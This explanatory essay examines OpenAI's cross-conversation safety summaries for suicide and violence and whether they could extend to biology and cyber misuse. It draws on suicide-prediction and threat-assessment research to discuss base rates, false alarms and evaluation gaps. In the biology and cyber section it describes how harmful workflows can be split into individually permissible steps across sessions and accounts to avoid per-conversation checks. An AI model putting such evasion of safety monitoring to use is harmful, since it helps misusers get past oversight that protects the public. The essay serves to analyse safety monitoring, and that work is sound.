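# Can Tracking Risk Across Conversations Work for Biology and Cyber as It Does for Suicide?

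## What is conversational risk-tracking, and what would extending it mean?

Conversational risk-tracking means judging, from what someone writes to a chatbot over time, whether that person may be in danger or may be a danger to others. The simplest safety checks cover a single message or conversation, while cross-session monitoring combines evidence from several conversations to judge a user's risk. In May 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described such a system for suicide, self-harm and violence. The company said it might look into something similar for biology and cyber safety, where the worry is that people will use its models to make biological weapons or break into computer systems.

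Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT on Monday night that he can't see the point of going on. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks for help with a list of which friends should get his guitar, his records and his dog. A model that has only Thursday's request in view has every reason to help cheerfully, since people move abroad all the time. With Monday's conversation beside it, the list looks like something a friend would ring him about. (He may still be moving abroad.)

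### How a safety summary works

OpenAI uses safety summaries for cases like this. They are short, temporary notes of safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use them when answering later ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, an OpenAI post of 14 May 2026, is the main public account of them.

The process starts when a conversation contains something that could matter later in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations, which for now means suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has not published the exact trigger, so outsiders can't tell whether one despairing sentence is enough or a pattern is needed. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning then writes the note. OpenAI mentions no human check before the note is used. The note should stick to facts, and OpenAI distinguishes it from the general memory that lets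 ChatGPT personalise its answers. OpenAI keeps the note for "a limited time" but does not say how long that is.

When the user comes back, the note should affect the answer only if it bears on a serious safety concern. In the invented case, Monday's note might record that the user expressed hopelessness about going on living. The note should make no difference if he asks for a pasta recipe on Wednesday, but it should affect the answer he gets on Thursday. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to such context by de-escalating, withholding harmful details or steering towards something safer. This builds on what it calls safe completion, in which the model declines the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. ChatGPT would therefore probably still help the man with his list, but also ask how he is doing and perhaps give him the number of a crisis line.

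OpenAI took advice on the design from psychiatrists and psychologists in its Global Physicians Network, including specialists in suicide prevention, self-harm and forensic psychology. The network has more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI asked the advisers when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context is relevant, and how long the model should keep considering it. Clinicians can at least draw on decades of research into warning signs for suicide, however reliable that research is.

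### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it designed to be difficult and to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses rose 50% when the subject was suicide or self-harm and 16% when it was harm to others. Across separate conversations, they rose 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

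These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates. If they are relative, a 52% improvement could take a model from 30 safe responses in a hundred to about 46, which would still fail most of the tests, or from 60 to about 91. If they are percentage points, 30 would become 82. Because a model can't respond safely more than 100% of the time, the earlier rate was at most 66% if the gain was relative, or 48% if it was in percentage points. Either way, the older version failed at least a third of the cross-conversation tests about harm to others. OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases, so this failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

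It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the notes themselves, because OpenAI reports one figure for the combined effect of introducing the notes and training ChatGPT to use them more carefully.

OpenAI scored the notes separately. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. The notes are therefore nearly always relevant, but somewhat less reliably accurate. OpenAI doesn't give the spread of scores, so it is unclear how much less. An average of 4.34 could come from notes that all score 4 or 5. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, it could also come from five in six notes getting the top score and the rest getting the lowest. A factual mistake matters more in a note than in an ordinary reply, because it can affect later conversations for as long as OpenAI keeps the note, and the user may not know the note exists.

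OpenAI also checked whether the extra context made ordinary conversations worse. It found that responses were broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is good evidence about the typical user, but much weaker evidence about someone for whom the system wrote a note by mistake, such as a crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses for work. If such people are few, they would barely affect the results of a comparison of everyday chats.

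Two other gaps matter more for whether the method would work in biology and cyber. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for creating summaries, so nobody outside the company knows how many people wrongly have one. It also gives no data on what happened to users afterwards, such as whether people who got a more careful answer sought help.

An outside test of parental alerts, a related system, suggests some caution about internal scores. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (updated October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Parental alerts have their own threshold and involve human reviewers, so the result doesn't apply directly to safety summaries, but explicit statements like these should be easy to detect.

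### Hits, misses and false alarms

A few statistical terms let us say exactly what is missing. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 users, of whom 20 are true cases (people who have the condition the monitor is meant to detect). The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless cases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

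The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The positive predictive value, which those papers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

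The last two are easy to confuse. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 5%, yet 49 of the 65 flags are wrong, or about three in four. Most flags are wrong because there are so many more harmless people who could be flagged by mistake.

ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or one or two in every 1,000, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this base rate meant 1.2 million people.

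Someone also has to label each user, which means deciding which row of the table they belong in. An outcome label records what happened, such as a suicide attempt or a confirmed intrusion into a computer network. A proxy label stands in for the outcome, such as an expert's judgement that a conversation is dangerous. OpenAI's 0.15% is based on proxy labels, because it counts people by what they wrote. Many of those people will never make an attempt, and some people who do will have written nothing that would be counted.

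OpenAI's evaluation of its safety updates also relies on proxies. A test conversation counts as high-risk because OpenAI designed it that way, so all the test cases fall in the top row of the table. The rate of safe responses therefore resembles sensitivity, but it measures how the model responded rather than whether the conversation was flagged. For the bottom row, the closest evidence OpenAI has published is the comparison of everyday chats, which doesn't provide a rate.

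### Three aims that are easy to confuse

How good these numbers need to be depends on what a flag triggers. OpenAI has at least three aims in looking for risk in conversations, and an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

The first is to answer more carefully, as safety summaries help ChatGPT to do. A change that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 has the same purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. A mistake usually has little effect on a harmless user, who perhaps sees an unneeded helpline number or misses a detail, so a monitor that is wrong three times in four may be acceptable for this purpose. The system also doesn't have to judge the person, only whether what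 came before changes the meaning of the request.

Restricting an account is a heavier step. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI's *Safety checks* already warns developers that the company may block individual end users over risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity. A vaccine researcher blocked by mistake would lose a working tool, so three wrong flags in four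 would be a serious problem here unless a person reviewed each one first.

The third aim is to predict an act. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. For self-harm, the gentler counterpart is Trusted Contact, which lets an adult nominate a friend or relative in advance. If automated systems detect a serious concern, a small team reviews the case, ideally within an hour, before OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice with no chat details. In both cases OpenAI acts on a belief about what a person may do next, and the natural way to check such beliefs is with outcome labels. OpenAI has not broken down the referrals, as Bot Mutiny points out, so there is no way to tell how many concerned someone who would have acted.

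Restriction and prediction often happen in the same review. OpenAI's staff ask whether the flagged activity breaks the rules "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". Either can be true without the other. A bored teenager can break the rules by asking for bomb instructions with no intention of building anything, and someone planning an attack can make only requests that the rules allow.

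### What OpenAI has said about biology and cyber

The May post has only one sentence about the extension. OpenAI wrote that, with careful safeguards, it "may explore whether similar methods can help" with other serious risks, giving biology and cyber safety as examples. This commits OpenAI to very little, and it leaves open whether these methods would include the notes and which of the three aims they would serve.

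OpenAI does not appear to have announced safety summaries for either field since then. None of the posts listed on its *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 has a title announcing them. But the company has adopted the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), from August, concerns business customers whose prompts OpenAI promises not to keep. Its existing checks for these customers evaluated each interaction on its own. OpenAI argued that harmful intent often shows only when several interactions are viewed together, as when people disguise threats as routine research. It therefore previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a limited signal about the type of activity, without giving its staff access to the content.

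In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the safeguards for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, handle context across conversations better and refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the stricter setting covers more dual-use risks, which come from knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, such as virology or searching for software flaws. This fits awkwardly between the first two aims, because the model answers more carefully but does so based on a judgement about the account. A security researcher whose account is judged higher-risk may find much of their ordinary work blocked.

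So cross-session monitoring for cyber misuse already exists. It is still unclear whether the May 2026 method, a short factual note that changes the meaning of a later request, would work there or in biology. OpenAI would need new answers to the questions it put to its clinicians, and the first, when to create a note, already looks harder. The man with the guitar wrote something worrying on Monday, and the note only had to carry it forward to Thursday. In a cyber case, a user might ask one week how to find out which machines on a network run outdated software, and the next week how to make a program run unattended on many machines at once. A system administrator might do both as routine work. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that accompanies the model) that a user can combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions and accounts into a harmful workflow.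 If each step is permissible, nothing in the first conversation would obviously trigger a note. A cyber version might have to keep notes on ordinary requests from a great many people, in case a few of those requests later combine into something harmful.

The time limit on notes would also need rethinking. OpenAI chose it with suicide and violence in mind, but a laboratory project or a slow cyber intrusion can take months. If notes expire too early, the system could miss the connection between conversations, but keeping them for months would leave active notes on many more harmless users.

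## How well validated are the suicide signals themselves?

The warning signs for suicide are much weaker than most people outside psychiatry would guess, even though suicide should be the harm for which they are best tested. Psychiatrists have spent decades studying what people said and did beforehand, but almost none of the evidence comes from conversations with a chatbot. The base rates are firmer, since governments have counted suicides for generations and the counts are fairly good.

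### What researchers can count

Suicide researchers have records of outcomes. When someone dies, a coroner or medical examiner usually decides whether it was suicide, and the death goes into a register. Hospitals record many of the attempts that people survive. Researchers can therefore run cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time and compare what was known at the start with what happened later. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases in total.

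Clinicians also have standard questions about suicide. The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used screening tool, starts with whether someone has wished to be dead and progresses to whether they have a plan and intend to carry it out. The last question on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, is how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks.

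Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, warn that medical examiners may miss up to a quarter of suicides, and that health records leave out attempts by people who never seek care. The records also don't distinguish self-harm with intent to die from self-harm without it. Still, researchers have estimated the size of some of these errors, which is possible only because there is an event to check the records against.

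### Why prediction does so badly

Researchers have good outcome labels for suicide, so they can measure how well they predict it, and they predict it very poorly. The psychologist Albert Rosen explained in 1954 why we should expect this. Very few people die by suicide in any given period, even among psychiatric patients, so false alarms outnumber correct flags, as in the invented example of 1,000 users.

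Rosen's problem would matter less if researchers had found a very strong predictor. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) covers 365 studies that followed people over time, with 3,428 estimates of how strongly a factor predicted a later outcome. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for suicidal thinking, attempts and deaths. No broad category of risk factor did much better than the rest, and prediction had not improved over fifty years of research.

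In the field's defense, the average study lasted nearly ten years, which made it poorly suited to identifying people in danger this week, and few studies combined several risk factors. Franklin and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop testing factors one at a time and train machine-learning algorithms to combine them.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored 0.80 or better on overall accuracy, but for most of them the positive predictive value for death was 1% or less. This means that at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

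Both results can be true of the same model. The usual measure of overall accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later dies than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Because the AUC compares one person from each group, it isn't affected by the groups' relative sizes. In a real clinic, the group who don't die may be hundreds of times larger.

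The review by Spittal and colleagues has the most recent numbers. In cohort studies of suicide, the algorithms had a pooled sensitivity of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 0.7% of the people in the studies died by suicide within a year. If such an algorithm scored 10,000 of these people, it would flag roughly 32 of the 70 or so who would die by suicide within a year, along with nearly 500 who wouldn't. So 6% of the flags would be correct, and more than half of the people who died would have been classified as low risk. Spittal and colleagues judged the algorithms no better than the paper questionnaires they were meant to replace.

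These figures may be too high or too low, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. In cohort studies of self-harm, the algorithms caught 46% of cases. They caught 82% in case-control studies, where researchers pick a group of known cases and compare them with selected controls. Choosing the cases in advance makes the task look easier than it is, which is a reason for caution about any monitor whose developers tested it on conversations they had written or selected to be high-risk.

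How much a flag is worth depends on the population. The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more probable it is for a true case than for a harmless one, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The pooled ratios in the review ran from about 6 to 10. Spittal and colleagues worked out what share of flags would be right in different groups, including for algorithms much better than any they had pooled:

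| Who, and what the algorithm predicts | Share it happens to within a year | Flags that are right, at a ratio of 10 | Flags that are right, at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| People leaving a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

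ChatGPT's users are closer to the top row than to the others. Of a million people in the general population, about 100 die by suicide each year. A monitor that caught half of those 100 with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 people who die by suicide and about 50,000 who don't.

The bottom row looks much more encouraging, but it covers a whole year. A hospital deciding which patients to call after discharge is concerned with the next few days or weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric facility, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, only 30% of flags would be correct even with a likelihood ratio of 20.

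Experts also struggle to predict suicide attempts. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock et al., 2022) studied 1,818 patients at very high risk, about 13% of whom attempted suicide within a month. Clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.67 for the next month and 0.60 for the next six months. Predictions from health records were slightly better. These clinicians were assessing patients in their care, whereas a reviewer at an AI company usually has only a transcript.

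### What health records can do

Simon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against this pessimism. They studied nearly 20 million outpatient visits by 3 million people in seven American health systems. The visits were either to mental health specialists or to primary care doctors who had recorded a mental health diagnosis. For each visit, they gave a statistical model up to five years of records, including diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays, earlier attempts and PHQ-9 answers. They trained the model on 65% of the visits and tested it on the rest, checking which patients attempted or died by suicide within 90 days.

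Among visits to specialists, the 5% with the highest scores preceded 43% of suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Within 90 days of one of those visits, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. The AUC was about 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths, and there was little sign of overfitting.

Simon and colleagues accept that a test whose positive results are right 5.4% of the time would be inadequate for diagnosis. But they note that doctors routinely use tools with similar or worse predictive values to decide who is at risk of a stroke or heart attack, and that those tools often count events over many years rather than 90 days. Most patients who take drugs to prevent a heart attack would not have had one anyway, and people don't regard prescribing the drugs as a mistake.

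Spittal and colleagues cite the same 43% and 48% to illustrate the problem with the approach. More than half of the attempts and deaths follow visits outside the top 5%, so if a hospital reserves its best treatment for high scorers, most of the people who needed it don't get it.

The two groups' numbers are closer than this suggests. Calculated from the published figures, a top-5% score has a likelihood ratio of about 9 for an attempt, close to the average in the 2025 review. The groups disagree about how to use a score. Simon and colleagues would use it to offer extra care, with a structured risk assessment when the 90-day risk of an attempt passes 5% and a safety plan when it passes 10%. Spittal and colleagues worry about services that use it to withhold care from everyone who scores below a cutoff.

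Official guidance is also divided. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a full assessment of needs after any episode of self-harm, and clinical guidelines in several countries advise against sorting these patients by risk to decide who gets care. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force has not advised primary care doctors to screen patients for suicide risk, but the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

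As with ChatGPT's flags, how accurate the signal needs to be depends on its use. A 5% predictive value is enough to justify offering someone an extra conversation, but far too low to conclude that the person will attempt suicide.

Health records also leave out things that people might tell a chatbot. Simon and colleagues note that their data contain nothing about job loss, bereavement or the end of a relationship, and they expect that such information would improve prediction. People tell ChatGPT about all of these, so conversations might add a good deal to the records, but testing this would require linking the two and following the users.

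### Warning signs in the last hours

Most of what goes into a health record is a risk factor, which indicates long-term risk. An old diagnosis of depression, for example, may double someone's risk for decades without making it any higher this week than last week. A warning sign is a change in what a person says or does that suggests near-term danger. Warning signs matter more for a chatbot because it has to decide how to answer now.

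*Warning signs for suicide* (Rudd, Berman and colleagues, 2006) presented the best-known list of warning signs, which a working group of the American Association of Suicidology had agreed on. The list included talk of suicide, heavier drinking or drug use, anger and hopelessness. *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts* (Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experts met in 2003 and drew on clinical experience, case reports, investigations after deaths and studies of the year before a suicide. They called their list preliminary and asked for systematic research. The list then went into websites, information cards, training courses and clinical guidelines, but nobody ran a controlled test of a broad set of the signs for well over a decade.

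Bagge and colleagues ran one. They interviewed 349 adults in five American hospitals, on average less than four days after a suicide attempt. Each patient described, hour by hour, the six hours before the attempt and the same six hours on the previous day. Comparing patients with themselves controls for risk factors such as age, diagnosis and history, which are the same on both days. Whatever differs may help to explain why the attempt happened on that day.

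Five of the 11 behaviours and events tested were more common before the attempt: communicating about suicide, putting personal affairs in order, drinking alcohol, a painful event involving another person, and reckless behaviour. Reckless behaviour was no longer linked to the attempt once the researchers took the others into account. Feelings of emptiness also rose, as did people's belief that others would be happier without them.

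This supports part of the 2006 list, and people might type two of the signs into a chatbot. The invented man who asks ChatGPT to help him decide who gets his guitar and his dog is arguably putting his affairs in order. Drinking or an argument with a partner would show up only if the user mentioned it.

The study has limits that matter for a monitor, though. Everyone in it had attempted suicide, so it can show which signs distinguish the hours before an attempt from the same hours a day earlier, but not how many people have the same signs and never make an attempt. By design, half of the six-hour periods ended in an attempt, whereas almost none do in ordinary life. The patients also described both periods after their attempts, which may have coloured their memories. Cross-session monitoring is meant to connect signs across several days, but this study, the best controlled evidence, compares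 periods only a day apart. It would miss a sign that appeared three days before the attempt and stayed, because that sign would be present in both periods.

Some suicide attempts leave almost no time for monitoring. Bagge and colleagues cite an Austrian study of 82 patients in which nearly half reported ten minutes or less between first thinking of the attempt and making it. An earlier conversation could not have mentioned that attempt, but it might have mentioned a previous crisis, since 65% of the patients in the American study had attempted suicide before.

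Warning signs also vary between groups. *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020* draws on police records of suicides across the country. Warning signs were common at every age, but older people stood out for verbal signs, particularly complaints of physical discomfort, while emotional signs made up the largest share among children and young adults. Police gathered this information after the deaths, when relatives had a reason to reinterpret ordinary remarks. A chatbot would receive such remarks before a death, among an enormous number of other questions about back pain and poor sleep.

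### People who say nothing

The most obvious signal is someone saying they are thinking about suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Only 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts when a researcher or clinician assessed them earlier. In studies outside psychiatric settings, whose participants are more like a chatbot's users, the figure was 22%.

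Some of the other 59% or 78% may have truthfully denied having suicidal thoughts at the time, as the assessment could come years before the death. The cohort studies in the review followed people for an average of nine years.

Denial in the stricter sense is also common. In earlier work that Simon and colleagues describe, a third of suicide attempts and deaths occurred among patients who had answered "not at all" to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. The outcome window was 90 days, so a long delay can't explain this. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports a survey of 14,322 adults in which 5% had thought about suicide in the past year, and 48% of those had not disclosed it.

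Most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. McHugh and colleagues found that 0.3% of people who expressed such thoughts in non-psychiatric cohorts later died by suicide, compared with 3.9% in psychiatric cohorts. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, followed 1,000 referrals to general adult psychiatry and found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of the emergency cases. The association between suicidal thoughts and suicide was very weak, and a symptom this common can't do much to identify the few patients who will die.

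Suicide plans seem to predict suicide better than suicidal thoughts do. McHugh and colleagues found that the odds of suicide were 8.5 times higher for people who reported suicide plans or threats, based on four studies, and about 3.2 times higher for people who reported suicidal thoughts of an unspecified kind. Four studies are limited evidence, but the result gives OpenAI some reason to look for signs of planning in particular.

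People may be more candid with a chatbot than with a doctor who could admit them to hospital. If so, a larger share of suicidal users would disclose something, but no one could tell from that which of them were going to act.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A separate figure, 0.05% of messages, covers a broader category that also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

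OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and estimated how often such conversations occur in real use. It calls these estimates an initial analysis that may change materially. It has not published the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of whatever system did the counting, or said whether it corrected the estimates for that system's errors.

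Those mistakes could be a large part of the total. Suppose the true share was 0.1%, and the system caught 80% of those users and wrongly flagged just 7 in every 10,000 others. It would report 0.15%, and nearly half of the users it flagged would be mistakes. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases. The system could just as well miss suicidal users, because those who only hint or say nothing don't count as explicit. So the 0.15% is a reasonable estimate of how often OpenAI's system detects explicit suicidal talk, but it doesn't reliably show how many users are suicidal.

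It is further still from a count of people who will die. At the general-population rate in the table above, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would have included about 80,000 suicides a year, or around 1,500 a week. OpenAI's 0.15% came to 1.2 million people. Even if every person who was going to die that week had been among them, they would have made up about one in 800. (ChatGPT's users may be at higher or lower risk than the general population, but they would have to be very different to change the picture.)

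OpenAI also reports how often clinicians agreed with each other on whether a model's response was desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. OpenAI has published no agreement rate for judgments of whether the user was in danger.

The experts' agreement of 71% to 77% is also weaker than it sounds, because two people who each approved half of the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI calls the reliability fair. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader scored the new model 91% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted. That score measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guides. If experts disagree about roughly one answer in four, a model that follows the guides won't always give the answer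 a clinician would.

### Recognising disclosure and predicting an act

The natural next step would be to follow users whom a chatbot flagged, with their consent, and compare their outcomes with those of similar users it didn't flag. There seems to be no such study. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field in August 2026 and described research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent". It also found no prospective research on how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help.

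Researchers have tested how chatbots respond to made-up disclosures, usually in a single message. Chatbots have become better at handling direct statements but do worse with hints, such as when a user mentions losing a job and then asks about high bridges. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues describe, chatbots responded inappropriately to prompts of this kind at least 20% of the time. They also struggled when researchers spread the clues over several messages. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, reports that chatbots' responses broadly matched expert judgement when the risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed to distinguish between the levels in between.

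These tests measure whether a chatbot recognises what someone has disclosed, which is much easier than predicting a death. The evidence is already in the conversation, so an expert can read the text and check the label the same day. Explicit suicidal talk also has a higher base rate than suicide, about 800 times as high in a given week on the rough figures above.

McHugh and colleagues showed that suicidal thoughts predict suicide poorly, but they still insist that every patient who expresses them needs a careful clinical assessment, because the thoughts are a sign of serious distress. Similarly, someone who tells ChatGPT that they can't go on should get a kind and careful answer even if they were never going to die by suicide. The same reasoning applies when a safety summary carries a disclosure into a later conversation.

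OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts also work this way. OpenAI describes the trigger as a user who "may be talking about self-harm" in a seriously concerning way, and warns that a notification may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. A friend who receives one learns that self-harm came up, but not how likely an attempt is, and nothing in the research suggests that OpenAI could estimate this.

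Recognizing suicide risk doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested. Even for text-based crisis services with human staff, they found evidence of less distress in the short term but not enough to show fewer suicidal thoughts or attempts.

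OpenAI has a way of recognising what users disclose and remembering it for a while, which experts have checked mainly by reading the model's answers. It has no proven method of predicting suicide. The question is therefore whether recognising and remembering disclosures would also work for biology and cyber, and that depends on users saying something recognisable.

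## What changes when the danger is to others and the user may hide it?

Violence against other people falls between suicide and the biological and cyber harms that OpenAI might address next. ChatGPT already tracks it with safety summaries, and some people planning violence do tell the chatbot. But they have a good reason to hide their plans, as does someone trying to break into a hospital's computers, because almost anyone who found out would try to stop them.

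OpenAI's tests don't help much here because OpenAI designed the conversations and hasn't said whether the people in them were trying to hide anything.

### How threat assessors work

Psychologists and police officers who try to stop planned attacks call their work threat assessment. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, distinguish it from traditional violence risk assessment, which uses the base rate of a person's group to estimate how dangerous that person is at one moment. A threat assessor follows one person in real time, considers the possible target, and tries to intervene. Guldimann and Meloy think terrorist attacks are too rare to predict accurately. They compare the job to managing an epidemic, in which doctors protect the most vulnerable people without trying to predict which of them will fall ill.

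Assessors look for warning behaviours, which are changes suggesting that someone may be moving towards an attack. Meloy and other researchers have described eight. The last column below is a guess at how each might appear in a conversation with a chatbot.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | What a chatbot might receive |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or starting an attack | Questions about a place or a weapon |
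| Fixation | A growing, pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life fall apart | The same grievance in conversation after conversation |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with past attackers | Admiring talk about past attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, often to test one's own capability | Nothing, unless the user mentions it |
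| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target, even if each activity is innocuous | A run of ordinary requests |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to attack | A statement of intent |
| Last resort | A sense that violence is necessary and time has run out | Talk of having no other way left |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | A request to help write the threat |

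Leakage is the closest equivalent to telling someone that you are suicidal, and it is the sign a chatbot is best placed to pick up. But it isn't clear that a chatbot counts as a third party. A man who tells a friend that he wants to shoot his colleagues knows that the friend might ring the police. He may treat ChatGPT more like a diary, and so might tell it more. But people also write in diaries about things they would never do, so the same sentence may be weaker evidence that he will act when he types it to a chatbot. No study seems to have compared threats made to chatbots with threats made to people.

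The best-known tool built on these behaviours is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. To the eight warning behaviours it adds ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology or a failed career. A trained assessor marks each of the 18 as present or absent. The tool has no cutoff score because it is meant to structure a professional's judgement rather than replace it. As a working hypothesis, a single warning behaviour is enough to start actively managing the case, while someone who shows only the longer-standing characteristics should be monitored.

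### Few attackers, and even fewer people to compare them with

Attackers are rare, so the studies are small. Guldimann and Meloy describe a study of 22 people who carried out terrorist attacks in Europe between 1980 and 2015. Raters using TRAP-18 agreed closely about them, and most of the attackers showed 13 of the 18 indicators. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many angry, isolated people with a failed career and an ideology never attack anyone.

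A larger study covered 111 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. At least 77% of them showed each of pathway behaviour, fixation, identification and leakage. This is encouraging for detecting attackers, but the study could not measure false alarms because everyone in the sample had carried out or planned an attack.

The researchers compared the 67 attackers who succeeded with the 44 whom the police stopped. They found detectable pathway behaviour in 72% of those who succeeded and 93% of those who were stopped. The successful attackers also depended less on online communities of like-minded people. Guldimann and Meloy can't say whether luck, stealth or poor intelligence work explains the gap in pathway behaviour. Whatever the explanation, developers who based a monitor only on thwarted plots would be learning from people who were unusually easy to notice.

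An independent study by Challacombe and Lucas comes closer to what a monitor needs. It compared 30 American "sovereign citizens" (people who reject the government's authority) who had committed violent or dangerous acts with 28 who had committed non-violent crimes. Several indicators were clearly linked to violence, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.70, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

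Still, 28 people is a very small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. Even if none of them had shown a particular sign, the true rate among people like them could be as high as 10%. They were also criminals from an extremist movement. The rate might be far lower among ordinary chatbot users, or higher among users who are novelists or true-crime fans.

Researchers also disagree about which signs matter. *Beyond binary*, a study of violent and non-violent roles in terrorism, reports that Challacombe and Lucas found leakage was associated with violence, while energy burst and novel aggression were more common in the non-violent group. Yet *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) cites Challacombe and Lucas's study in support of a group of four behaviours that includes energy burst but not leakage, and that professionals treat as a sign of high or imminent risk.

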